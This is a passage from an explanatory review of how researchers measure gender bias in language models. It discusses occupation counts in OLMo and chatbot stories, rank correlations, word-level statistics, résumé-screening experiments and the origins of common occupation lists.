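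An earlier model in the same family was trained on data that skewed male. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2026) traced 220 occupations from Dolma, the training corpus of the first OLMo, to the model's output. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words. The strongest female association was for "homemaker", at 84.8%.

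They then collected more than three million texts from the base model, a fine-tuned version and an "Instruct" version also trained on preferences. The prompts were neutral, favourable or unfavourable, such as "The highly capable [occupation] works". A text counted as female or male only if all its gendered words were of one gender. The researchers discarded texts with no gendered words or with words of both genders, which would include the first-person nurse and the baker whose brother drives the van.

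| | Average change in female share from the corpus | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma corpus | | 0.25 |
| Base model | −8.5 points | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model | +10.5 points | 0.21 |
| Instruct model | +27.1 points | 0.25 |

The last column uses the per-occupation measure from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which ranges from 0 (an even split) to 0.5. Women were even rarer in the base model's output than in its corpus. The Instruct model added the most women, but on this measure it was still as far from an even split as the corpus.

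One reason is that some jobs passed the midpoint. In architecture and engineering, the distance from the midpoint fell from 0.38 for the base model to 0.01 after fine-tuning, then rose to 0.20 for the Instruct model, where most of the characters were women. Cleaning jobs were nearly balanced in the base model's texts, but their distance grew from 0.04 to 0.25 and then 0.33. The measure ignores direction, so the average combines engineering jobs that switched from male to female with cleaning jobs that became less balanced.

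The increase was also uneven across occupational groups. Compared with the corpus, the Instruct model's female share was 51.8 points higher in the life and social sciences and 50.9 points higher in architecture and engineering, but only 10.0 points higher in construction and 7.1 points higher in installation and repair.

The sector scores give a rough estimate of how this changed the odds. In the corpus, engineering jobs were 0.31 from an even split and construction jobs were 0.37. Since both sectors lean male, this suggests female shares of about 19% and 13%. Adding the increases gives about 70% and 23% for the Instruct model. The odds of a woman rose about tenfold in engineering but only doubled in construction, and the gap between the two sectors widened from 6 points to 47. These are sector averages, and the counting method differs between corpus and output, but the difference is probably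 too large to be a rounding error.

In the first OLMo, the odds changed by different factors for different occupations. Post-training greatly weakened or reversed the association of men with engineering, but changed their association with building sites and repair shops much less. If OLMo 3 changed in a similar way, a regression with one number per stage would hide most of the change.

Thaler and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data had this effect because they were less skewed than Dolma, with 61% male and 39% female associations. The audit of OLMo 3's data makes this explanation less convincing, because the occupation mentions in that data also leaned male and the odds of a woman still rose sharply. Thaler and colleagues give a more specific explanation for the preference stage. Gendered words leaned male in both the preferred and the rejected answers, but by 12.8% in the preferred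 ones and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training uses the contrast between the two, so it could push a model towards women even though both sets lean male. This contrast can't explain why the odds rose in OLMo 3 before the preference stage.

The two studies also found different results for the base models. The first OLMo's base model under-represented women, while OLMo 3's over-represented them relative to the workforce. The models had different training data, but the studies also used different prompts and ways of identifying gender, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

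### Female characters across ten chatbots

The OLMo models are small research models, but Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2. They asked each one for the opening of a story, "including the full name of the main character, who is a [occupation]". Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, or 7,950 in all.

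To avoid the problems with counting pronouns, they identified gender from the character's name. A program estimated how likely each name was to be male or female, and they left out the few names it could not classify. The program was right for 98.77% of the 3,000 stories they checked by hand.

Women were typically the main characters in 65% to just over 80% of a model's stories. In 35 of the 106 occupations, at least 80% of the characters were women, while men reached that share in only five. The skew toward women extended to jobs that people regard as neutral or slightly masculine, such as lawyer. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes earlier work by Spillner that apparently found a similar pattern in ChatGPT stories, with women over-represented in stereotypically female fields but also in some stereotypically male ones.

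Chen and colleagues summarise the overall lean with an average deviation. For N occupations, it is

(1/N) × Σ (male share in the model's stories − male share in the reference)

The reference is either US labour statistics or Kennison and Trofe's human stereotype ratings, converted to a scale from 0% to 100% male. All ten models had a lower percentage of men than either reference, and were 14 to 29 percentage points below the labour statistics.

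This formula calculates a difference for each occupation but then averages them. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so any two models with the same average male share get the same score, and the two models in the nurse and engineer example would again be indistinguishable. Similarly, Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment with AI résumé screening in which the average gap between male and female candidates was near zero, although women did worse in some male-dominated jobs and better in some female-dominated ones.

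#### Whose ranking do the models match?

For the differences between occupations, Chen and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If a model and a reference agree on which of two jobs is more male, the pair counts as an agreement:

tau = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

A tau of 1 means the same order throughout, and 0 means as many disagreements as agreements. Without ties, a tau of 0.74 means that 87% of the pairs are in the same order. These are the results for four of the ten models, including the highest and lowest values of tau:

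| Model | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with human ratings | Average deviation in male share from labour statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.56 | 0.64 | −0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | −0.18 |

In all ten models, the ranking was closer to the human ratings than to the labour statistics. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models reflect what people believe about jobs more than who does them. However, the margin is small for GPT-4o, and the labour statistics combine some occupations that the ratings treat separately, such as writers and authors. When two nouns share one workforce figure, the statistics provide no order for a model to match.

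Kendall's tau ignores how far apart the occupations are. A model in which 99% of nurses and 98% of engineers were women would put those two jobs in the same order as a model with 99% and 5%. The high correlations therefore support the title's "same stereotypes" only as a claim about the order of the occupations. A job that people see as somewhat male can keep its place in the ranking and still have mostly female characters in the stories.

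Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the surplus of women. To check, they ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model without this kind of training, and 82% of its main characters were men. The contrast fits their explanation, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text. The OLMo studies are better evidence because they compare versions of one model.

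### Shift and exaggeration

A better summary would report two numbers, one for the overall shift towards women or men and one for how strongly the occupations differ. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) do this for more than 1.5 million worker profiles that GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium generated across 41 occupations. Their prompt required the model to fill in a gender field, so they did not have to infer gender.

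Researchers fitted a curve to each model's share of women in each occupation, plotted against the share in US labour statistics. The curve's height at the median occupation, where about 36% of workers are women, measures the model's overall shift towards women or men. Its steepness measures how much the model exaggerates the differences between occupations. If the curve is steeper than it would be for a perfect match, the model makes mostly female jobs more female and mostly male jobs more male.

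At that median point, the female share was 7 to 11 percentage points above the real one in GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek, and 7.6 points below it in Gemini. The curve was steeper than a perfect match for all four, though only barely for Gemini, so the exaggeration is more consistent than the shift. The shift also depends on the method. When van der Linden and colleagues pooled the four models, the curve put women 6.1 points below their real share, although three of the four separate curves put them above it and women were slightly over-represented in a plain average over occupations.

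They also found that some real models behave much like the all-or-nothing model in the opening example. DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every profile in the typical occupation the same gender. The more common gender in the typical occupation made up 99% of GPT-4's profiles and 89% of Gemini's.

The gender a model gave most often to an occupation was not always the one a stereotype would predict. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the one in the real workforce, and in 20 of those 27 the model produced mostly women. Only 23% of US chefs are women, but all four models produced mostly female chefs. Gemini's engineers were 78% female, against 15% in the workforce, and its software developers were 85% female, against 20%. Men were most over-represented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. The first OLMo showed much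 the same division between professional and manual jobs.

An even split within each occupation is possible, at least for some prompts. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gender difference of about 2% across 25 occupations, even without its method for reducing bias. With the method, Claude wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of the 25 occupations. GPT-4 Turbo still wrote more stories about women than about men for 68% of the occupations, and it wrote more about men for none.

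### Is a higher female total a gain in itself?

Arguably, including more women is progress even if the order of the occupations stays the same. Women were rare in the texts that earlier models learned from and wrote, and being left out is a representational harm. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research finding that people were less likely to see a career as attainable if they did not see themselves in it, and that role models who defy a stereotype increased motivation. They accept that the surplus of women in high-status jobs could be "aspirational". Chen and colleagues also allow that the surplus might challenge existing stereotypes, but worry that it could create new ones and misrepresent the workforce.

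The role-model argument is a good one for engineers, chemists and software developers. In those jobs, some models raised the total and also replaced a male default with a female one. A model whose engineers are 78% female does not seem to be simply repeating the old stereotype. Whether 78% is too high depends on whether the aim is to match the workforce or to split each job evenly, and neither aim follows from the data.

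But the argument depends on which jobs the additional women hold. A girl who is curious about carpentry gains nothing from another female secretary, and the studies found the fewest women in manual jobs, which also had some of the smallest increases in the first OLMo. The argument also applies to boys. If nearly all nurses in a model's stories are already women, making the rest women raises the female total but removes the few male role models. A higher total is therefore a gain when it comes from jobs in which women were rare, and the total alone doesn't show whether it does.

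Balanced counts also don't show how the model writes about the women it adds. For prompts that stated a gender, Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the narratives varied in content by turning each one into a list of numbers and calculating how far apart the lists were. In the base model, narratives about women were slightly more varied than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made the men's narratives much more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. The women's narratives became only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after fine-tuning, and after the two later stages they were not significantly more varied than in the base model. The summed regression estimates put the women's narratives about half a standard deviation below the men's in variety after each stage. This reversal did not occur when the prompt left the gender to the model.

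## Does gender remain in a text once the gendered words are taken out?

Counting "she" and "he" cannot detect the difference in variety between the women's and men's narratives. To find out how much gender a text conveys without gendered words, researchers delete them and check whether the remaining words still distinguish women from men.

### Biographies without names or pronouns

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected almost 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, which An and colleagues later used for their experiment with first names. De-Arteaga's team trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the biography, some using the full text and others using a version without first names and gendered pronouns.

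For each occupation, the researchers calculated the classifier's true positive rate separately for women and men. This rate is the proportion of people in that job whom the classifier identifies correctly. Women tended to have the lower rate in occupations with few women, and the pattern remained after names and pronouns were removed.

A gap like this can make an existing imbalance worse. Let π be the female share of an occupation, and let T_f and T_m be the true positive rates for women and men. Among the people whom the classifier correctly identifies, the female share is

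π × T_f / (π × T_f + (1 − π) × T_m)

Suppose that 15% of surgeons are women, and that a classifier correctly identifies 55% of the female surgeons and 70% of the male ones. Women would make up only 12% of the surgeons it correctly identifies. A recruiter who used the classifier to search for surgeons would start with a pool even more male than the profession.

The remaining signal needs careful interpretation for two reasons. First, deleting names and pronouns leaves other openly gendered words, such as "husband" or the name of a women's college. The dietitian's biography two sections earlier mentioned a pregnancy. Second, the biographies describe real people, and the careers of women and men differ. If female doctors more often work in paediatrics, "children" will be a clue to a doctor's gender even when every biography is accurate. The classifier's success would then reflect the labour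 market, not a stereotype in the writing.

### Résumés with a randomly assigned gender

An experiment can avoid the second problem by inventing the people. *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026), the résumé study mentioned in the last section, took this approach. As Bot Mutiny explains, the researchers assigned a gender at random in the prompts, so the fictional women and men had no real careers that could differ.

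Six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, 60 per occupation from each model. *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) lists the models as Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek 3.2. Women's résumés more often emphasised friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion.

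The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier to tell whether the model had written each résumé for a woman or a man. It was right 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing with equal numbers of women and men. Since the prompts differed only in the stated gender, the models must have introduced the differences that the classifier detected.

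Some of these differences are in biographical details rather than adjectives. Stanford University (2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT, given the same initial information about hypothetical women and men, wrote résumés that made the women younger and less experienced. A graduation year is not a gendered word, but in a large set of résumés like these it would help a classifier to separate women from men.

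To tell whether the women's or the men's résumés depart from the model's default, one also needs résumés from prompts that don't state a gender. If these resembled the men's, men would be the model's default. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), a registered plan for what appears to be the same project, included this third condition.

#### How weak clues add up

An accuracy of 81% can come from combining many weak clues, so the gender of these résumés need not be obvious. For example, 19 clues, such as whether a résumé mentions mentoring, might each point to the right gender only 60% of the time. A reader who noticed one of them would do little better than a coin toss, but if the clues are independent, a majority vote among all 19 is right 81% of the time.

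Real clues overlap, so reaching the same accuracy would take more of them, or stronger ones. Still, a classifier can learn hundreds of small tendencies from thousands of labelled résumés, while an employer sees a few dozen and never learns which gender the prompt specified. Bot Mutiny similarly notes that the 81% does not measure how accurately an employer could identify a real applicant's gender.

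The 81% figure also depends on the classifier. A better one might detect more, so 81% is a lower limit on how much gender the words convey, at least for résumés like these. For the same reason, a classifier that did no better than chance would not show that the words convey no gender.

### Which words differ?

Marked Words, a method from *Marked Personas* (2023), identifies the words that separate two groups, which a classifier's accuracy doesn't do. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe people of various genders and ethnicities, then looked for words that distinguish each marked group from an unmarked one. "Marked" and "unmarked" come from the idea of markedness in the first section, and men are the unmarked group for gender.

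Simply ranking words by how much more often they occur in women's texts would favour rare words, since a word that occurs four times in one set and once in the other has a ratio of four to one by accident as easily as by design. Marked Words uses an older statistic that takes this into account. It has three steps:

1. Count how often each word w occurs in the women's texts (f) and in the men's texts (m), and add a small number a to both counts. This number reflects how common the word is in a background collection of text, and it pulls rare words towards no difference.
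2. Calculate the log odds of the word in each set and subtract one from the other: δ = log(f′ / (N_f − f′)) − log(m′ / (N_m − m′)). Here f′ and m′ are the counts after the addition, and N_f and N_m are the total numbers of words, adjusted in the same way.
3. Divide δ by its approximate standard error, √(1/f′ + 1/m′), to get a z-score. Scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 count as statistically significant.

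The next table applies this to invented biographies of engineers, with 10,000 words about women and 10,000 about men. The background adds 1,000 words to each total.

| Word | Women's texts | Men's texts | Added to both | δ | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentor | 40 | 15 | 3 | 0.87 | 3.1 |
| built | 20 | 45 | 3 | −0.74 | −2.9 |
| trailblazing | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| engineer | 120 | 118 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

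"Trailblazing" has the largest difference in log odds, but it is so rare that chance could easily explain the difference. "Mentor" and "built" pass the test. Nobody had to put either word on a list in advance, which is the main advantage over a marker count.

However, the method tests every word in the texts, and of 1,000 words with no real difference, up to about 50 will pass a threshold of 1.96 by chance. A long list of significant words therefore needs a stricter threshold or a check on new texts.

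Pronouns and words such as "woman" also pass easily, so they have to be set aside before the rest of the list is informative. In a separate check, Cheng and colleagues deleted pronouns and explicit references to gender, race and ethnicity, then trained classifiers to identify which group a description was about. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time. The prompts had asked for a description of a person's identity, which presumably invites more stereotypes than a request for a résumé.

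Words that pass the test can be complimentary and still form a stereotype. In *Marked Personas*, the descriptions of Black women focused on strength and resilience. Such praise can imply that a group can endure hardship, and it leaves out other qualities. A score that only separated positive words from negative ones would count these descriptions as favourable.

#### More women, in different words

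Mickel and colleagues applied a version of this method to their personas and biographies for 63 occupations. They first used the Gender Association Method, the pronoun-based count from the first section, to sort the texts by gender. When the prompts left gender open, the models wrote about women more often than men. They also compared older and newer models, and think developers have intervened to change the proportions.

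The descriptions of women and men still showed statistically significant differences in many words. Mickel and colleagues see stereotypes in these differences, along with what they call neoliberal ideals, which present success as a matter of individual effort. On this reading, a biography that praises a woman for overcoming barriers can imply that overcoming them is her own responsibility. This interpretation is much more open to dispute than the difference in wording, since other readers might see the same biography as an accurate account of what women in the job have faced.

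Sorting texts by the gender that the model chose can confuse differences between genders with differences between occupations, a problem that random assignment avoids. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies of nurses, 90 of them about women, and 100 of engineers, 20 of them about women. The word "patients" appears in every nurse's biography and in none of the engineers'.

The word then occurs in 90 of 110 biographies of women (82%) but in only 10 of 90 biographies of men (11%). The model wrote about male and female nurses in exactly the same way, so the difference comes from which jobs the women have. Marked Words would still flag the word as strongly female.

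Comparing women and men within one occupation removes this effect, and so does specifying gender in the prompt so that every job has as many women as men. But a single occupation may have too few texts about one gender for a reliable comparison, and a model may write differently about a woman when the prompt specifies her gender.

### From a signal to a decision

None of this shows that the remaining signal affects anybody. A model might describe women and men differently but still treat them the same way. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this when GPT-5 suggested jobs for 24 simulated Italian graduates under 35. The jobs did not differ significantly between women and men, but the wording did. With only 24 profiles, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in the jobs.

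The PNAS study had the models score the résumés as well. A woman might score lower because of the label identifying her as a woman or because of the words a model used when it wrote her résumé. To separate the two effects, the researchers also changed the label from female to male without changing the résumé.

An invented example shows how the effects add up. A résumé written for a man scores 80 with a male label and 79 with a female one. A résumé written for a woman scores 79 with a male label and 78 with a female one. The female label lowers the score by one point, and so does the wording written for a woman. A woman who uses a model to write her résumé therefore scores two points lower than a man who does the same, if the employer uses a model to read them.

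Antipov reports that the models could rate the same document differently when only its label changed, and that the wording of the generated résumés also affected the scores.

This is good evidence that wording affects the scores models give résumés, but not that the models infer an applicant's gender from it. If the label already states the gender, the wording adds no information about it. A model may score helpfulness lower than leadership for any applicant. Deleting gendered words would not stop the woman from getting the lower score, because the first model put "helpful" in her résumé and the second model doesn't need to detect that she is a woman to score it lower.

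The experiment doesn't test whether human employers respond in the same way. A follow-up could give recruiters the résumés without names and pronouns, asking half to guess each applicant's gender and the other half to score the applicants. If the guesses were no better than chance but the scores still differed, the wording would be affecting decisions without conveying gender to the recruiters.

### How an average hides opposite effects

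Across all 98 occupations, the average difference between women's and men's scores was close to zero. But in occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, they scored higher by about the same amount.

These two effects cancel out in an average. How completely they do so depends on the list of occupations, as in this example with invented numbers of jobs:

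| Type of occupation | Women's score relative to men's | Jobs on the first list | Jobs on the second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few women | −2.7% | 20 | 40 |
| Mixed | 0% | 58 | 48 |
| Mostly women | +2.7% | 20 | 10 |
| Average over 98 jobs | | 0% | −0.8% |

The model treats each type of job the same way in both columns. It appears fair with the first list and biased against women with the second because an average of this kind depends as much on the jobs listed as on the model.

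One could instead average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction, so that opposite effects don't cancel. Both lists would then give about 1.1% or 1.4%. But chance differences wouldn't cancel either. If a perfectly fair model scored 30 women and 30 men for each job, random variation would produce a gap in nearly every occupation, and the average size would be above zero. Researchers can estimate how much of the figure is chance by shuffling the gender labels and recalculating it. Reporting the gaps separately for each type of occupation is simpler and keeps their direction.

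Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, suggests in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the cancelling effects explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. One example may be a talk by Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024), which appears to be an early version of this research. They reported that language models discriminated against women, more strongly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations, and did not describe an average near zero. The change could be due to a different mix of occupations or to two years of development in the models.

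The same thing happens with real applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied race, not gender, in 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used screening algorithms from one company. Earlier research had pooled the company's data and found little sign of disadvantage. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 25.87% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the algorithm disadvantaged them by the standards of US employment law.

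#### How much does a gap of 2.7% matter?

A gap of 2.7% is small, and two recruiters reading the same résumé would probably differ by more. But many employers use scores to decide who gets through the first round, so even a small gap can determine whether applicants near the cut-off are rejected.

Suppose men's scores average 75 and women's average 73 (about 2.7% lower), and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. If the cut-off is 75, half of the men pass but only about 45% of the women. In the PNAS study's hiring simulation, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to be shortlisted in the occupations with the fewest women.

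When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models also recommended pay that was 1.6% lower on average for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with a large pay gap between women and men, the difference could be as much as $186. Unlike the differences in scores, the differences in pay don't cancel out across occupations. Carrasco Farré notes that they are far smaller than the real pay gap, but that automated screening can apply a small bias to thousands or millions of applications.

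Some of the results depend on how the prompt conveys gender. When the prompt used a female or male first name instead of a label, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 recommended more, a difference that labels alone would not have shown.

All of these figures come from controlled experiments in English with fictional applicants. The experiments measured how the models handle such documents and involved no hiring decisions by real employers.

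#### Asking the models to be fair

An instruction to be neutral about gender made almost no difference, while one to favour women raised their scores by more than 20%, whatever the occupation.

The second instruction can't solve the problem. If women's scores start 2.7% below men's in one type of job and 2.7% above them in another, adding 20 percentage points to both gives +17.3% and +22.7%. The difference between the two types of job is still 5.4 points, and men are now at a large disadvantage in both. Similarly, when the share of female characters in stories rose overall, many of the differences between occupations remained.

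Giving the models detailed information about an applicant's education and experience worked better at the writing stage. The résumés for women and men then differed less, presumably because the models had fewer gaps to fill with assumptions. The label still biased the scores, however, and an employer who wants to remove that bias has to keep the label out of the scoring prompt.

### Sentences without gendered associations

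Deleting the gendered words from a résumé leaves words like "friendly" and "nurse", which are associated with one gender without stating it. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belém, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested language models on sentences from which they had tried to exclude such associations as well as explicitly gendered words.

The researchers used the training text to give each word the corrected co-occurrence score from the second section, with "she" and "he" as the only gendered words. A sentence qualified only if every word in it, apart from the pronoun, had a score close to zero. They had a language model write new sentences that met this condition, and they also took the qualifying sentences from two older tests of gender bias, WinoBias and Winogender.

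Each sentence comes in two versions that differ only in the pronoun. An invented example is "I hope she finds a seat" and "I hope he finds a seat". The researchers counted a model's behaviour as fair if it gave the two versions nearly equal probabilities.

Belém and colleagues tested 28 models, which met this standard for only 9% to 41% of the sentences. They conclude that gender bias does not come only from gender-related words. If so, removing every stereotyped noun and adjective from a prompt would not make the model neutral.

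The result is striking, but it may have a simpler explanation, because the score used to select the sentences corrects for how common each pronoun is. In the second section's invented corpus, for example, "baker" scores zero even though it has three times as many male neighbours as female ones. A sentence made up entirely of such words would pass the filter, and "he" would still be the better prediction.

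A model that had learned only one thing about gender, the ratio of "he" to "she" in English Wikipedia, would give "he" a probability of about 77% in every sentence. It would fail the test each time without associating any noun, trait or action with either gender. A general preference for one pronoun is still a bias, and it affects who appears in a model's texts, but it is a different problem from stereotypes about nurses and carpenters and would need a different remedy.

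The pattern of failures can help separate the two explanations. If a model prefers the same pronoun by roughly the same margin in every sentence, its general preference explains the result. If it prefers "she" in some sentences and "he" in others, something in the sentences must be responsible, possibly combinations of words, since no single word has a strong gender association. For example, "long hair" might be gendered in a large corpus even if "long" and "hair" are each close to neutral.

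The 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current chatbots, which might err in the opposite direction. In the stories that Chen and colleagues collected from ten chatbots, most of the main characters were women, so post-training may have replaced a general preference for "he" with one for "she". Such a preference could not come from the pronoun ratio in ordinary English text. Running the same sentences through a model before and after post-training would show whether the preference exists.

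## Which occupation lists are used, and what are the results compared with?

An average over occupations depends on which jobs researchers put on the list. They often reuse lists from earlier papers, and several of the best-known lists date from 2016 to 2020.

### Where the nouns come from

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used 327 occupation words to measure gender in embeddings trained on Google News. They chose occupations because people find them easy to interpret and often have stereotypes about them. Their description of the test doesn't give a source for the words.

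The list covers more than ordinary jobs. The twelve words at the female end of the scale include "nurse" and "librarian", but also "homemaker" and "socialite". The male end includes "architect" and "broadcaster", but also "warrior", "magician" and "protege". Many entries come from public life, sport and the stage. An average over the list gives "socialite" the same weight as "nurse", although there are far fewer socialites than nurses.

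Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, needed occupations they could follow through the twentieth century. They took US census data recoded into the job categories of 1950 and matched the categories to single words by hand, which gave them 76 words. The fixed categories make decades comparable, but they reflect an older economy, so the list includes blacksmith, shoemaker, weaver and postmaster but not programmer or receptionist. It covers science well, with separate entries for statistician, geologist, physicist, mathematician and chemist.

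In April 2018, two teams published tests of how computer programs link pronouns to people in a sentence. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) introduced Winogender in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced WinoBias in a paper with almost the same title.

Winogender has 60 occupations. Fifty come from the supplement to the 2017 paper by Caliskan and colleagues that introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, and the same researchers supplied seven more privately. Rudinger and colleagues added the other three, "doctor", "firefighter" and "secretary". Every occupation is a single word, so the list leaves out truck drivers, flight attendants and home health aides, and includes vague nouns such as "worker" and "technician".

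For WinoBias, Zhao and colleagues took 40 occupations from the US government's labour statistics for 2017. The list is split evenly between majority-male and majority-female occupations, and the average female share is 50.6%. It has many manual and service jobs, such as mover, janitor, cashier and housekeeper, but no scientist or engineer.

The even division works poorly for occupations in the middle of the list. WinoBias treats "salesperson" as a male occupation and "editor" as a female one, although salespeople are 48% women and editors 52%. The test counts a program that links "she" to an editor as following a stereotype, but a difference of four percentage points is hardly enough to create one.

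OpenAI's report on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes a test with 388 occupations. The researchers give examples, including "legislator", "millwright" and "midwife", but no source for the list. For 83% of the occupations, GPT-3 was more likely to continue a prompt such as "The detective was a" with a male word than a female one.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which occupations are on the list. A model that reproduced the US workforce exactly would lean male for 50% of the occupations in WinoBias, and for all of them on a list of masons, millwrights and sheriffs. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 78% for a later model and compares this with GPT-3's 83%. But the later test used 323 occupations, so the choice of occupations could account for some or all of the difference.

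#### Official classifications and the model's own list

Some newer lists draw on systematic government catalogues of jobs. *Hire Me or Not?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built 73,500 prompts from a standard occupational classification. A catalogue includes unglamorous jobs that a researcher might not think of, but researchers still have to choose which jobs to use. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022) used US employment data to select jobs dominated by one gender, such as skincare specialist (98.2% women) and manicurist (83.0%). Such a list is good for detecting strong stereotypes, but it can't show how a model treats occupations with a more even mix of men and women.

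Official lists also leave open how to weight the titles. If every title counts equally, a job with five thousand workers affects the average as much as one with five million. Weighting each title by its number of workers would describe the workforce better, but a few large occupations would dominate the result.

*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) took its list of jobs from GPT-2's output. The study prompted the model about women and men, and examined the jobs it named more than 35 times. More of these were dominated by men than by women, and only "writer", "reporter" and "sales representative" were roughly neutral. This method covers the jobs that a model writes about, but every model produces its own list, so a comparison between two models mixes differences in gender associations with differences in vocabulary.

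### From 284 titles to 15

In their study of OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues began with 284 titles from the lists of Bolukbasi and Garg. Since Bolukbasi and colleagues alone report 327, some titles had apparently disappeared before the documented filtering begins. It has three steps:

1. The researchers checked the titles against the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations, which has 43 groups at the level they used. They dropped titles for people who are not in employment, such as "student", "retiree", "philanthropist" and "housewife". They also dropped non-standard or illegal occupations, such as "assassin" and "mobster".
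2. They kept only titles that occur at least 500 times in the model's fine-tuning data, which left 84.
3. They selected 15 of these from across the range of female shares in the workforce, with the help of preliminary tests of the model.

The remaining occupations are artist, author, carpenter, chef, doctor, engineer, entrepreneur, gardener, mechanic, nurse, professor, programmer, scientist, secretary and teacher. Each selection step is defensible. The frequency threshold, for example, makes sense in a study that also examines how the training data present each job. But the final list has no drivers, cleaners, cashiers or factory workers, who make up a large part of the workforce. How often a job appears in a chatbot's training data depends on what people write about, and they presumably write more about entrepreneurs than about cashiers.

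The selection also limits which patterns the study can find. Gadhia and colleagues describe three groups among the 15: mostly male jobs that the base model made female, mostly male jobs that it kept male, and mostly female jobs that it kept female. No group covers mostly female jobs that the model made male. Such jobs may have been rare, given the base model's female lean, but readers can't tell from the final 15 alone whether they were rare or the researchers left them out.

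### Titles that cause problems

Some occupation titles specify gender. If a model makes every waitress a woman, that isn't evidence of a stereotype, because "waitress" means a woman. Garg and colleagues excluded "fireman" and "mailman" for this reason, and Bolukbasi and colleagues left "businesswoman" out of their table of extreme occupations. Less obvious cases can be missed. The GPT-3 report gives "professor emeritus" as an example of a strongly male-leaning occupation, but "emeritus" is a masculine Latin form, and many universities call a retired woman "professor emerita".

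Some occupation lists include titles that are not paid jobs. "Housewife" and "homemaker" both fall outside the labour statistics, which count paid employment, and "housewife", unlike "homemaker", is also explicitly gendered. Dropping both is reasonable if the aim is to compare a model with the workforce, but it removes some of the strongest gender associations in the language. "Homemaker" was the most female word in Bolukbasi's list and had the strongest female association in the Dolma corpus. By contrast, Garg's list counts "student" and "retired" as occupations.

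Some occupation words have more than one meaning. "Smith" is a trade and a common surname, and a "conductor" may work on a train or with an orchestra. Garg and colleagues left both words out of their regressions. WinoBias includes "sewer" for a person who sews, though readers are more likely to know the word as a drain.

**Rare titles.** A model may have seen a rare occupation title too seldom for a reliable measurement, or its vocabulary may not include the title at all. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) leaves out some of the Winogender occupations because they were missing from its model's vocabulary. However, leaving out rare titles can make a model look less biased than it is. Rudinger and colleagues point out that a program that has seen an occupation only a few times may rely too heavily on the pronouns that happened to occur with it. If so, a frequency threshold will remove some of the titles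 with the strongest bias.

**Broad titles.** To compare a model with labour statistics, researchers have to match every title to a category, and the two often differ in scope. These are some of the matches that Gadhia and colleagues made:

| Title in the prompt | Category in the US labour statistics |
|---|---|
| doctor | Other physicians |
| gardener | Landscaping and groundskeeping workers |
| entrepreneur | Managers, all other |
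| engineer | Architecture and engineering occupations |
| scientist | Life, physical, and social science occupations |
| teacher | Education, training, and library occupations |

They note that the category for entrepreneurs is only the closest one available, and that the last three categories are broad. The figure for teachers therefore includes librarians.

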